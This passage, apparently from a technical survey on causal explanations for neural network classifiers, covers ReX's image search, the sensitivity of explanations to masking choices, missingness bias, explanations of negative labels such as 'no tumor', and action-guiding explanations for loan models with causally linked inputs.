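When A is visible, the classifier returns the original label unless ψ is true. When A is masked, it does so unless φ is true. Pixel A alone therefore guarantees the label exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable. In that case, A is minimal exactly when the empty region does not guarantee the label, which means that φ is satisfiable. So {A} is a multi-context explanation exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not, which is the standard DP-complete problem. (The full image must have the original label, so ψ must be false when all its variables are true. We can check this first, and if it fails, we already know that ψ is satisfiable.)

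Kelly and Chockler's claim would therefore imply that every NP problem is in co-NP, which most experts think is false. The correction agrees with the known result that recognizing a prime implicant of an arbitrary formula is DP-complete. The correction also affects their corollary that checking abductive explanations is co-NP-complete, because abductive explanations are multi-context explanations with every possible input in K. Their results for necessary explanations and for single-context complete explanations stand, because testing a proposed region takes only one or two runs.

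Finding a small abductive explanation for a neural network's decision is harder still. Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that deciding whether a decision has an abductive explanation of at most a given size is Σ₂^P-complete for networks with several layers. For a perceptron, which only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, the question can be answered in polynomial time. The corresponding question for sufficient explanations is in NP, because a proposed region can be checked by running the network once.

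### Classifiers that are easier to explain

Most of these difficulties disappear if the classifier is monotonic. A region that yields the label when all other pixels are masked then also yields it when only some of them are. Minimality can be checked by removing one pixel at a time, because if a smaller part of the region were sufficient, the region would keep the label after losing any one pixel outside that part. To find a minimal region, we can start from the full image and mask one pixel at a time, restoring each pixel whose masking changes the label. This takes one run of the classifier per pixel.

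On the toy image, masking in the order grass, ears, tail, whiskers leaves {T}, since in that order only masking the tail changes the label. Starting with the tail leaves {E, W}. Both are minimal, but this method doesn't necessarily find the smallest explanation. Suppose a monotonic classifier requires at least one visible pixel from each of many pairs. Its smallest explanation is the smallest set of pixels that includes a member of every pair. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

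Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, give an exact method for another special case, read-once formulas. Each variable appears only once in such a formula, so we can draw it as a tree. The method calculates classical responsibility in two passes through the tree, in time proportional to the formula's length.

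The toy rule T ∨ (E ∧ W) is read-once. The first pass works up from the variables and counts how many must change to reverse each part of the formula. With everything visible, E ∧ W takes one change, since masking either region makes it false. The whole formula takes two, because both T and E ∧ W must become false. The second pass works back down and counts how many other variables must change before each one becomes decisive. The count is one for T, because E or W must be masked to make E ∧ W false. It is also one for E and for W, because T must be masked. Each region's degree is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, the same as we found by listing the causes.

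Image classifiers generally belong to neither of these classes. A network is not a short formula, and it need not be monotonic, as the ladybug photograph showed. Dependent features add to the difficulty because the search must then consider contingencies again. Chockler and colleagues therefore use an approximation instead.

### How ReX searches an image

With its default settings, ReX ranks the pixels in steps 1 to 6 below and builds an explanation from the ranking in step 7:

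1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Test the combinations of visible rectangles, masking the rest. There are 15 combinations apart from the blank image, but ReX already knows the label of the full image, so 14 runs are enough.
3. Give each rectangle a score based on the combinations that keep the label.
4. Choose the combination with the smallest area that keeps the label, and split its rectangles into four again. Repeat the tests on the new pieces.
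5. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
6. Repeat the whole procedure from 20 random starting splits, and merge the scores into one map.
7. Starting from a blank image, reveal the pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

Suppose the first split happens to match the four regions of the toy image. Ten of the 15 combinations yield "cat": the eight that include the tail, {E, W}, and {E, W, G}. If the tail has 400 pixels and the ears and whiskers have 100 each, {E, W} has the smallest area of the ten, so ReX examines it further and ignores the tail in that round.

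Neither the ears nor the whiskers are enough alone, so ReX can't mask one while it examines the other. It keeps the whiskers visible while splitting the ears, then does the reverse. The region that stays visible gains no score while ReX examines the other.

A single starting split can be uninformative. If the decisive part of a photograph is exactly in the middle, a split into quarters may cut it into four equally important pieces, which all get the same score. ReX then has to start again from a different split. Merging several splits also reduces the influence of any one set of boundaries. Chockler and colleagues' formula divides each rectangle's score equally among its pixels and averages the results over the starting splits. ReX's *Configuration* page also describes an option to multiply the maps together, which changes their appearance but has a limited effect on the explanations.

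Chockler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. The map was crude after one starting split, but with more splits it showed a peak on each side of the person. After 100, the strongest peak was around the rear tire. The rear tire alone was enough for the label "bus", while an explanation centered on the front tire also had to include a small piece of the rear one.

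ReX can find several explanations by searching the map with small circles called spotlights, ten by default. If the pixels inside a circle are not enough to produce the label, ReX enlarges or moves the circle. It then selects explanations that do not overlap, although the user can allow some overlap.

### Two ways to score the parts

Step 3 is less settled than the rest of the procedure because Chockler and colleagues' Algorithm 1 does not match their definition of sufficient responsibility. For each part, the algorithm searches for a masked image that keeps the original label with that part visible but would lose the label if that part were masked too. The part's score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of masked parts in any such image. *Responsibility and Blame* used this formula for classical responsibility, and *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), an earlier paper from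 the same project, counted masked parts in the same way.

The requirement that masking the part would change the label appears only in the accompanying text, not in the pseudocode. Without it, every region would score 1, even the grass, because the full image keeps its label when nothing is masked. The table applies the version in the text to the toy image.

| Region | What we must mask before the region becomes critical | Algorithm 1 | Sufficient responsibility |
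|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | Ears or whiskers | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ears | Tail | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whiskers | Tail | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Grass | Never critical | 0 | 0 |

The difference can affect the result. If the tail ranks first, step 7 reveals it and stops at {T}. If the tail, ears and whiskers are tied, the program might reveal the ears before the tail and return {E, T}, which is not minimal.

Other descriptions of ReX fit the definition better than the algorithm does. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient by itself scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5. Chockler and colleagues give a score of 1/2 to each of two rectangles that the label requires together, but Algorithm 1 would give each a score of 1, because masking either one from the full image loses the label. The program's documentation does not resolve the conflict, because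 ReX's *resp_maps* page lists a function that updates the scores from combinations that keep the label but gives no formula.

### Runs and seconds

Chockler and colleagues bound the number of times ReX runs the classifier by

O(2^s × n × N)

where s is the number of parts in each split, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting splits. The O means that the bound ignores constant factors. Testing the combinations in one split takes up to 2^s runs, and in the worst case the splitting continues down to individual pixels. Since s and N are fixed, the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the image.

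With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, the formula gives about 16 million runs, but a typical search should need far fewer. Suppose the splits are equal and a single quarter keeps the label each time. Seven rounds then reach pieces of fewer than 10 pixels. At 14 runs per round, that is 98 runs for each starting split and 1,960 for all twenty, plus the runs needed to build the explanation.

The bound depends on how many combinations ReX pursues. Each rectangle belongs to eight of the 15 combinations, so ReX could split the same rectangle many times if it examined every successful combination separately, as the pseudocode does. The proof doesn't include this repetition. By default, ReX avoids it by keeping only the smallest combination. Keeping them all may cause a significant slowdown, according to its documentation.

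Chockler and colleagues timed the tools on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor. ReX took about 4 seconds to produce a map and about 6 seconds in total. LIME also took about 4 seconds to produce its map, and RISE took about 10. Methods that use the network's gradients took about 3 seconds. Grad-CAM, which reads the network's internal layers, produced its map almost instantly, but extracting a sufficient region brought its total to about 4 seconds because its noisier ranking meant the program had to add more pixels before the label returned.

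### What the output guarantees

In principle, ReX always finds a sufficient region, because revealing enough pixels eventually restores the full image. However, rounding errors on graphics processors can vary with the number of images processed in a batch. According to the documentation, a region can yield the label in a batch of 64 images but fail when the network receives it alone. Requiring a minimum confidence makes this less likely.

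There is no such guarantee that the explanation is minimal. By default, ReX reveals pixels ten at a time, so up to nine of the last ten may be unnecessary. More unnecessary pixels can remain when the map has two peaks of similar height. ReX then collects pixels from both peaks until those from one are enough to produce the label, and the pixels from the other stay in the explanation. Searching inside a spotlight reduces this problem.

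The ranking may also be misleading, because ReX assumes that the most important pixels lie in the highest-scoring rectangles. An important pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones could violate this assumption. Chockler and colleagues say this can happen in principle, especially in images designed to fool a classifier, but that they do not encounter it in practice.

One could improve the result by masking each pixel of the finished explanation in turn and leaving it masked whenever the label stays the same. For a region of 1,500 pixels, this would take 1,500 more runs of the classifier. Chockler and colleagues' algorithm does not include this step. Even with this step, the explanation would be guaranteed minimal only if the classifier were monotonic. In other classifiers, masking several pixels together may preserve the label even when masking any one of them changes it.

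It is hard to measure how far ReX's explanations are from minimal, because computing the exact answer for a photograph is infeasible. Its ranking of variables can be tested directly on small formulas. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues adapted ReX to networks that predict the values of logical formulas and compared its scores with exact degrees of responsibility. On random formulas with ten variables, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two was 0.072, where 0 is a perfect match. The other black-box tools they tested did worse. This supports the general approach, but an image has thousands of times as many variables, and a good ranking does not ensure that the final region is minimal.

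### Searching for complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler use the same ranking to look for complete explanations. Their program starts with a blank image and a copy of the original photograph. At each step, it takes the next pixel in the ranking, reveals it in the first image and masks it in the second. It stops when the classifier gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and gives the second a different label.

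If the ranking for the toy image is tail, ears, whiskers, grass, the program starts with the tail. The classifier outputs "cat" both when the program reveals only the tail in the blank image and when it masks only the tail in the original. The program then adds the ears. Revealing the tail and ears still gives "cat", but masking both leaves only the whiskers and grass, which gives "not cat". The program then returns {E, T}, which is a complete explanation.

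To match the original confidence as well, a second procedure adds the adjustment pixels. It starts with low-scoring pixels if the classifier's confidence on the complete explanation is too high, and with high-scoring pixels if it is too low. The procedure always succeeds because the full image matches the original confidence. Computing all the explanations on an Nvidia A100 took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 seconds for Swin-T.

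Kelly and Chockler describe the program as an approximation to multi-context complete explanations, where K contains every masking of the image. But at each step it tests only the two images that define an ordinary complete explanation. Under the earlier rule O = E ∧ (W ∨ ¬G), the ears rank first because they are the only sufficient explanation. The program therefore stops at {E}, although the multi-context complete explanation is {E, W}. Testing a random sample of other maskings might expose such a failure but could not rule one out.

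## Which altered images should count as alternatives?

ReX and similar tools compare an image with altered versions of it, so someone has to decide beforehand what replaces the masked pixels. This choice can change the explanation. Suppose a program labels a photograph "daytime" if its average brightness is at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A photograph with 100 pixels, 80 white and 20 black, has an average of 0.8, so it gets the label.

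| Mask | Sufficient explanations | Necessary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | any 50 white pixels | any 31 white pixels |
| Gray (0.4) | any 17 white pixels | any 51 white pixels |
| White (1) | the empty region | none |

Every row uses the same program and photograph. With a black mask, it takes 50 white pixels to raise the average brightness to 0.5. A gray mask supplies some of the brightness, so 17 white pixels are enough. A white mask supplies all of it, and masking can then only make the image brighter, so no region is necessary.

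Real networks are sensitive to the mask too. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) masked a photograph of an ibex with four different values: the lowest pixel value, the highest, the average and zero. (Zero need not be black, because networks usually receive rescaled pixel values.) Each mask led to a different region that the network EfficientNet-V2 labeled "ibex", and none of the four regions contained any part of the animal.

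They also measured the overlap between regions found with different masks, using the Dice score, which is 0 for regions with no pixels in common and 1 for identical regions. For ReX, the average score was between 0.50 and 0.65 on ImageNet, depending on the network, and between 0.31 and 0.39 on PASCAL VOC. The regions also differed in size. On ImageNet, the average sufficient region for ResNet50 covered 2.9% of the image when the mask was zero and 7.0% when it was the highest value.

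### From one mask to every possible image

Kelly and Chockler replace the single mask value with a masking function, which can assign a different substitute to each pixel. The substitutes can come from a blurred copy of the image or another photograph. One can also use a set K of contexts to require that a region pass the test with many alternatives.

| What surrounds the region | What a sufficient region shows | Main difficulty |
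|---|---|---|
| One constant color | It yields the label on a plain background | The color may influence the label |
| Blur or noise | It yields the label when the rest has lost its detail | A blurred lawn is still green, and noise adds texture |
| Another photograph | It outweighs the evidence in that photograph | The result depends on the photograph |
| Every partial masking of the original | It yields the label whatever else in the image is visible | There are 2ⁿ maskings, all with the same substitute values |
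| Every possible image | It yields the label in any surroundings | The region may have to be very large |

In the "daytime" example with a gray mask, 17 white pixels are no longer enough once the black pixels are visible. Keeping the label under every partial masking requires 30 white pixels, and keeping it in every possible image requires 50. Using the black mask also resulted in 50, because black is the least favorable color for the label "daytime". A single mask of that kind is as strict a test as all possible images, but a neural network may not have a color that is least favorable everywhere.

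### Are masked images a fair test?

Networks learn from ordinary photographs, so a photograph with a large black rectangle in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any they were trained on. The objection to masking tests is that they may measure how the network reacts to the mask rather than how it uses the remaining pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to identify the object, so the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

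They therefore proposed testing heat maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels from every image and retraining the network. A large drop in accuracy then suggests that the pixels were informative. Retraining is less useful for a causal explanation, because it produces a different classifier from the one whose decision we want to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that the test is also biased. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 62% accurate when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but only 5% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice uses any information about the network. Blurring a heat map cannot add such information either, yet it improved the map's score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

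In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet50 labeled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. Across ImageNet, blacking out half of each image in small squares shifted the labels toward a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of an image was black, the labels had little to do with its contents.

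This bias can make causal explanations too small or too large. If the mask pushes the network toward "crossword puzzle", masking a few unimportant squares may be enough to change the label, so a necessary explanation can be too small. A sufficient explanation may need extra pixels to overcome the same push. If the mask instead pushes the network toward the original label, almost any region will seem sufficient.

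Jain and colleagues also ran LIME on the ResNet50 with eight mask colors and compared the top-ranked parts for all 28 color pairs. The rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. Masking the top-ranked parts changed the network's label no faster than masking random parts, so this test could not show whether a ranking was any good.

Some masks also look like real content in the images they are meant to blank out. Smooth water looks dark in radar images, so a black patch may resemble a flood. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares masks for flood detection, notes that black can be a poor way to represent absence in some fields. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that a ResNet50V2 classifies some commonly used blank images with high confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a classifier of satellite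 and aerial scenes still gave its label a score of 0.38 after most pixels were blacked out.

If ReX reports that a region yields "ibex" on a gray background, anyone can run the network and confirm it. The objection doesn't make this causal explanation false, but it puts in doubt whether it explains why the original photograph received the label. The difference between masked and ordinary inputs is also a problem for audits, because a dishonest developer can exploit it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, cite work on classifiers built to hide their use of race or gender from tools that rely on altered inputs.

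Sridhar and colleagues give the example of a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often each label occurs on masked and clean images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are the same. If the network labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the divergence is about 0.37. Some of the shift toward "healthy" may be correct, since the mask can hide the tumor. But the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central squares, where tumors were most likely to be.

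Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores:

corrected scores = W × original scores + b

The matrix W and the constants b are chosen so that the corrected scores for a masked image give the clean image's label as often as possible. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables of patient data, often by more than retraining did. However, the masks used for fitting are placed at random and sometimes hide the tumor, so the correction learns to return "tumor" even then. That is the wrong response in a test of whether the tumor is necessary for the label. The explanations also describe the corrected classifier, which may give a different label from the original one.

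### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another remedy is to have an image generator fill the gap with something realistic, such as lawn where the cat was. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) applies this to LIME and widens each masked patch to remove all trace of the object's outline. Its explanations scored better than those of standard LIME and of an earlier version that also used generated content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

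The generating program may put back what the test was meant to remove. If only a cat's ears are visible, it may paint the rest of a cat around them. The ears then seem sufficient, but the classifier has received an image of a whole cat. Similarly, masking only the ears may not change the label, because the program paints new ones. *Back to the Baseline* reports a case in which one explanation method chose scattered pixels for removal and another chose a more structured set. The program rebuilt the same content both times, so the two methods received identical scores.

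Kelly and colleagues, whose program alters medical scans to change their label, object that such methods explain one black box with another. In their experiments, a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones, changed the label of most brain scans. But the altered scans differed greatly from the originals and closely resembled one another, as if the generative network had learned a single way to produce the other label.

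### Switching off part of the network

Some networks don't need a substitute for the masked parts of an image. A vision transformer divides an image into squares and processes each as a separate unit, or token, so a test can leave out the tokens for the masked squares. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network kept its original label even after losing large parts of an image, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Mask color can't affect these results because nothing fills the masked squares. However, the explanation is coarser, because a 224 × 224-pixel photograph divided into squares of 16 × 16 pixels has only 196 squares to switch on or off, instead of 50,176 pixels.

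Most older image classifiers are convolutional networks, which need a complete image. Each position in a convolutional layer takes its value from a small window of the layer before, often 3 × 3 positions. Chanchal and colleagues' Activation-Deactivation carries a record of the masked pixels through such a network:

1. Record a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each masked one.
2. After each convolution, calculate the share of every position's window that was visible.
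3. If the share exceeds a threshold τ, record a 1 for that position. Otherwise record a 0.
4. Before the next convolution, set the network's values to zero at every position with a 0. Do the same before and after any step that changes the size of the layer.

This differs from painting the pixels with zeros, because layers often add a constant to their results. If the constant is 0.2, a window full of zeros produces 0.2, and the next layer processes that value as if it came from visible pixels. Activation-Deactivation resets such outputs to zero, in this layer and later ones. When every pixel is visible, the network gives exactly its usual output.

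The edges of a region are harder to handle. In a row of seven pixels with the first three visible, recorded as 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, the three-pixel window around the fourth position contains one visible pixel. With τ = 0 that is enough to keep the position active, so the record becomes 1 1 1 1 0 0 0, and after another layer 1 1 1 1 1 0 0. With τ = 1/2 the boundary in this example doesn't move, but in two dimensions the corner of a visible square would disappear, because only four of the nine positions in its window are visible. Chanchal and colleagues call the mixing of masked and visible parts leakage. It is worst when the masked pixels are scattered, because nearly every window then contains something visible.

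They tested the method with τ = 0 on three convolutional networks, using 150 images from each of three datasets. To measure a region's robustness, they pasted it onto 100 backgrounds and calculated the proportion of the resulting images that received the original label. This proportion is the β of Halpern's partial explanations, with the backgrounds as K. On solid colors, regions found with Activation-Deactivation were 30–40% more robust on average than those found by other methods. No single mask value was best for every network and dataset. Robustness was much lower when the backgrounds were photographs of other objects, at about 20% even for regions that had to keep 90% of the original confidence. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a network's output for a plain background favors almost no label over the others, whereas a photograph already contains evidence for its own label.

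The comparison partly reflects size, because Activation-Deactivation usually produced larger regions than the four masks, and a larger region is more likely to keep its label. The advantage was clearest for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2. For RegNetY on ImageNet, the average region covered 7.7% of the image, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for the masks, and for EfficientNet-V2 it covered 16.3%, compared with 9.3% to 10.3%. Chanchal and colleagues themselves discount one rival method's good results because its regions were so large. But they report that their own regions contained little that could be deleted without losing the label or the required confidence. Their regions also weren't just enlarged versions of the masks' regions, since the average Dice score between the two was only 0.05 for RegNetY on PASCAL VOC.

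For the ibex, the new region did include part of the animal. That is reassuring but proves little, since networks can use cues that people would not. The method avoids a mask, but it needs access to the network's internal layers and so far works only for convolutional networks. It also changes what "sufficient" means, because the region yields the label in a network with some of its values switched off. Someone who can only submit images can therefore no longer check the explanation.

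### Brain scans with different masks

In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and tried several masks on a network that detects strokes. They trained the network on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, and it classified 97% of the test scans correctly. When they set the masked parts to zero, the explanations overlapped the damaged tissue or lay close to it. When they filled the masked parts with patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations highlighted a different area of the brain. Using the average intensity of the stroke patients' scans as the mask gave no interpretable result.

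They suggest that the healthy patches may have revealed other regions that the network uses. Another possible reason is that the patients' scans came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so the network could have learned differences between the collections that have nothing to do with strokes. Navaratnarajah and colleagues aligned all the scans to the same template to reduce such differences, but this would not remove every trace of the scanner. Their evaluation was small and relied on individual examples, so it cannot establish which mask best matches what the network relies on.

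Masking with healthy tissue also requires the region to produce "stroke" despite evidence for the opposite label, whereas masking with zeros tests whether the region is enough for "stroke" when there is no other usable signal.

### Explaining "no tumor"

A constant mask is least useful for explaining a negative label, because a blank scan may already have that label. Chockler and Halpern therefore use real or possible scans as the alternatives and apply Halpern's two measures unchanged, β for sufficiency and α for necessity.

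A radiologist can explain a finding of no tumor by saying that certain pixels could not be part of a tumor, which corresponds to sufficiency, or by saying what would have to look different for there to be one, which corresponds to necessity.

The rarity of tumors creates a problem for the definition. Suppose a classifier labels 1 scan in 200 "tumor". If we fix a single brain pixel at its value in a healthy scan, hardly any labels change, so the classifier returns "no tumor" for about 199 of every 200 scans, and β is about 0.995. The necessity score α is high too, because in most healthy scans we could paint a tumor that includes this pixel. The pixel therefore counts as an excellent partial explanation of "no tumor", although it gives no reason to believe the brain is healthy.

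We can calculate how much an explanation must achieve to do better. Let p be the share of scans labeled "tumor", and let r be the share of those that change to "no tumor" when we fix the chosen pixels. If fixing them never produces a new "tumor" label, then

β = 1 − p(1 − r)

An irrelevant pixel has r = 0, so its β is 1 − p. The table shows how large r must be to reach each of two thresholds.

| Scans labeled "tumor" | β of an irrelevant pixel | r needed for β = 0.99 | r needed for β = 0.999 |
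|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.995 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 in 5 | 0.6 | 97.5% | 99.75% |

Chockler and Halpern recommend using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. Each measure makes the other more effective, as the table shows. If 1 scan in 200 shows a tumor, a threshold of 0.99 excludes nothing. If 2 in 5 do, an explanation must rule out nearly every tumor to meet the same threshold, so it has to include pixels from all the most likely sites.

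They also suggest lowering β to concentrate an explanation on the most suspicious regions, which seems to contradict this advice. Suppose, for example, that 2 in 5 scans show a tumor, always at one of four sites, which account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the tumors. Fixing healthy values at the first site gives β = 0.8. Adding the second raises it to 0.92, the third to 0.98, and the fourth to 1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects the first two sites, and a threshold of 0.98 selects the first three. Lowering β shortens the explanation, but the threshold must stay well above 0.6, the score of an irrelevant pixel.

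Another way to concentrate on suspicious regions is to restrict K to scans in which everything outside them is white or another neutral color. But if the classifier tends to label masked scans "healthy", as Sridhar and colleagues' network did, nearly any pixel will again seem sufficient for "no tumor".

Medical knowledge can make the explanation simpler. If tumors have a minimum size, a grid of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size leaves no room for one. Suppose the smallest tumor is a disk 10 pixels across. The widest gaps in a square grid are diagonal, so a spacing of 9 pixels leaves gaps of almost 13, and a small tumor could fit between the grid points. A spacing of 7 leaves diagonal gaps of 9.9, which is just small enough. For a 224 × 224-pixel scan, this grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the image.

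Such a net would show that the patient has no tumor of that kind in the scanned slice. It would explain the classifier's decision only if the classifier also returned "no tumor" for nearly every scan in K with those pixel values fixed. A classifier that responds to irrelevant texture between the grid points might not do so. Similarly, Chockler and Halpern suggest that an explanation of why a seascape contains no cat can ignore the sea because cats don't live there, but the classifier may not have learned that.

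In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that no existing tool could explain an absence, such as "no tumor", because the tools depend on a ranking of the pixels and there is no obvious way to rank them for an absence. Two years later, Kelly and colleagues stated that sufficient and complete explanations can be applied to negative labels, but found them "less insightful" there. Their program for altering scans doesn't need a ranking. It takes the new pixel values from a "tumor" scan, and either takes the location of the change from the same scan or lets a clinician choose it. In one case where the classifier had missed a real tumor, a small change to the scan made it return "tumor".

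This provides the necessity half of an explanation. If no smaller part of the alteration could produce the label "tumor", the altered pixels are an actual cause of "no tumor" in the model that uses colors instead of switches. The program doesn't guarantee that no smaller part would be enough, because it changes whole patches and looks only for an approximately minimal change. It also doesn't look for the other half, a set of pixels across the likely tumor sites whose values would keep the label at "no tumor" in nearly every scan.

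## What changes when input features cause one another?

In the two-layer models used for image classifiers, no pixel affects another. The colors of neighboring pixels are correlated because the pixels often show the same surface, such as an animal's fur, in the same light. Changing one pixel's color in the file does not change its neighbors' colors.

In some data, changing one input can change others. For example, a program that assesses loans may take both income and expenses as inputs, and a higher income can lead to higher expenses. The same problem can arise in image classifiers that work in two stages, where the first reports concepts such as medical findings and the second uses them to choose a label. Heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs, so a model with both findings as inputs cannot treat them as independent.

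Chockler and Halpern also construct a case with two pixels. Both have power, but whenever the first is on, it switches the second off. The label is "active" if either is on. The equations are the same as for Suzy and Billy, with power in place of throws. Powering the first pixel is an actual cause of the label but not a but-for cause, because without it the second pixel would light up and the label would still be "active". Explanation tools would still identify the first pixel, but only because they don't account for the coupling. If we turn off the first pixel in the image file, the second stays off and the label changes.

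The tools get this case right because treating inputs as independent amounts to holding all the other inputs at their actual values, which is a contingency that AC2 allows. So whenever changing a set of inputs alters the label in the two-layer model, that set also passes AC2 in a model with causal links between the inputs. But the set may not be minimal in that model, because changing one input could also change others and so be enough to alter the label.

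Chockler and Halpern knew of no approach that dealt with causal links between input features, and they proposed these links as a research topic. A year later, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues still assumed that features were independent.

### Two questions about a rejected loan

A rejected applicant might ask why the program gave this output for these numbers, or what to do to get a different one. The program alone determines the answer to the question about its output. The question about what to do also depends on how the applicant's income, savings and debts affect one another. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, calls an answer about the program a model explanation and an answer about what to do an action-guiding explanation. He uses a loan example with these equations:

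- Savings = 0.3 × Income + Deposit
- Loan = 1 if Income + 5 × Savings is over 225,000, and 0 otherwise
- Box = 1 if Savings is over 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise

Deposit is the amount the applicant started with, and Box records whether the applicant rents a safety deposit box. Suppose someone has an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500, and therefore savings of 25,000. The total is 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan. If we change only the income on the form, it must exceed 100,000 for the bank to approve the loan. But savings rise with income, so each extra unit of income adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the total, and an income just over 85,000 is enough. Both figures are correct, but the higher one assumes that savings stay fixed, so the lower one is the income the applicant would need to reach through a raise.

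The box example shows how much the two answers can differ. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a classifier trained on past applications might learn to rely on the box. "You have a box" could then explain the classifier's output well, but renting one would not get anybody a loan. This assumes the bank decides by the formula and the classifier only predicts the bank's decisions. If the bank let the classifier decide, renting a box would get people loans.

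### Explanations that guide action

Beckers distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency, including weak and direct sufficiency. Facts are weakly sufficient for an outcome if setting them by intervention produces it in every context, provided nobody intervenes on anything else (Halpern's condition SC3). They are directly sufficient if they produce it whatever values the other variables take, as in an abductive explanation. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are only weakly sufficient. They lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, but an applicant who is told that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings and be refused.

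Direct sufficiency prevents this misunderstanding but rules out many useful explanations. Beckers instead adds a list N of variables that nobody may interfere with, including the outcome. His sufficient explanation is the pair (X = x, N). Setting X to x must fix the value of every variable in N, whatever values the variables outside X and N take. The income and the deposit then explain the loan as long as nobody interferes with the savings. Such an explanation is good if no other explanation that is true of the case uses only a subset of its facts and protected variables.

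A counterfactual explanation has the same form but adds a second set of values that would guarantee a different outcome. For the applicant with an income of 75,000, the explanation is that income was 75,000 rather than just over 85,000, with the deposit held at 2,500 and savings allowed to change with income. Beckers proves that an explanation of this type, with nothing superfluous, exists exactly when X = x passes the 2015 test for actual causation with those alternative values. Most work on counterfactual explanations uses no contingencies. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that this work relies on but-for reasoning and so misses preemption.

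Beckers's own definition of an actual cause lies between these two kinds of explanation. X = x rather than x′ is a cause if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would not give an explanation at least as good. For example, an applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. No change in income would lose this person the loan, because the deposit of 50,000 is enough by itself. But an income of 250,000 guarantees the loan even with no savings, and an income of 200,000 does not. Having an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore a cause of the approval. This is useful to know for someone thinking of changing jobs and spending the savings.

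The comparison also rules out some bad advice. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. The fire guarantees survival only if the sprinklers work, while the absence of a fire guarantees it either way, so the fire is not a cause of the building's survival.

Beckers proves that if no input affects another, the three kinds of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are the corresponding kinds of counterfactual dependence and of causation. In that case, leaving the other inputs alone has the same effect as holding them fixed, and every combination of their values occurs in some context. A method that assumes independence therefore can't distinguish the raise to 85,000 from the raise to 100,000.

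Beckers also applies actual causation to fairness. In one example, Billy rejects every religious job applicant, Cindy rejects every non-religious one, and one rejection is enough to rule an applicant out. Nobody is hired, so religion makes no difference to the outcome under the but-for test, and the process passes a standard test of counterfactual fairness. But Billy plainly rejects religious applicants because of their religion. Actual causation captures this because a religious applicant would be hired if we changed their religion while holding Cindy's decision at its actual value, which is not to reject them.

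### A causal model in front of a neural network

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute actual causes when the inputs affect one another. A causal model determines the inputs, and a neural network turns them into a prediction. In their main example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank classifies anyone with a score of at least 0.5 as high risk. There are five yes-or-no inputs: high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, unsecured exposure (roughly, debt with nothing to back it) and a guarantor. Three of them depend on others:

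- Expenses = Income ⊕ U₃
- Cashflow = (Expenses ∧ ¬Income) ⊕ U₂
- Exposure = (Cashflow ∧ ¬Guarantor) ⊕ U₄

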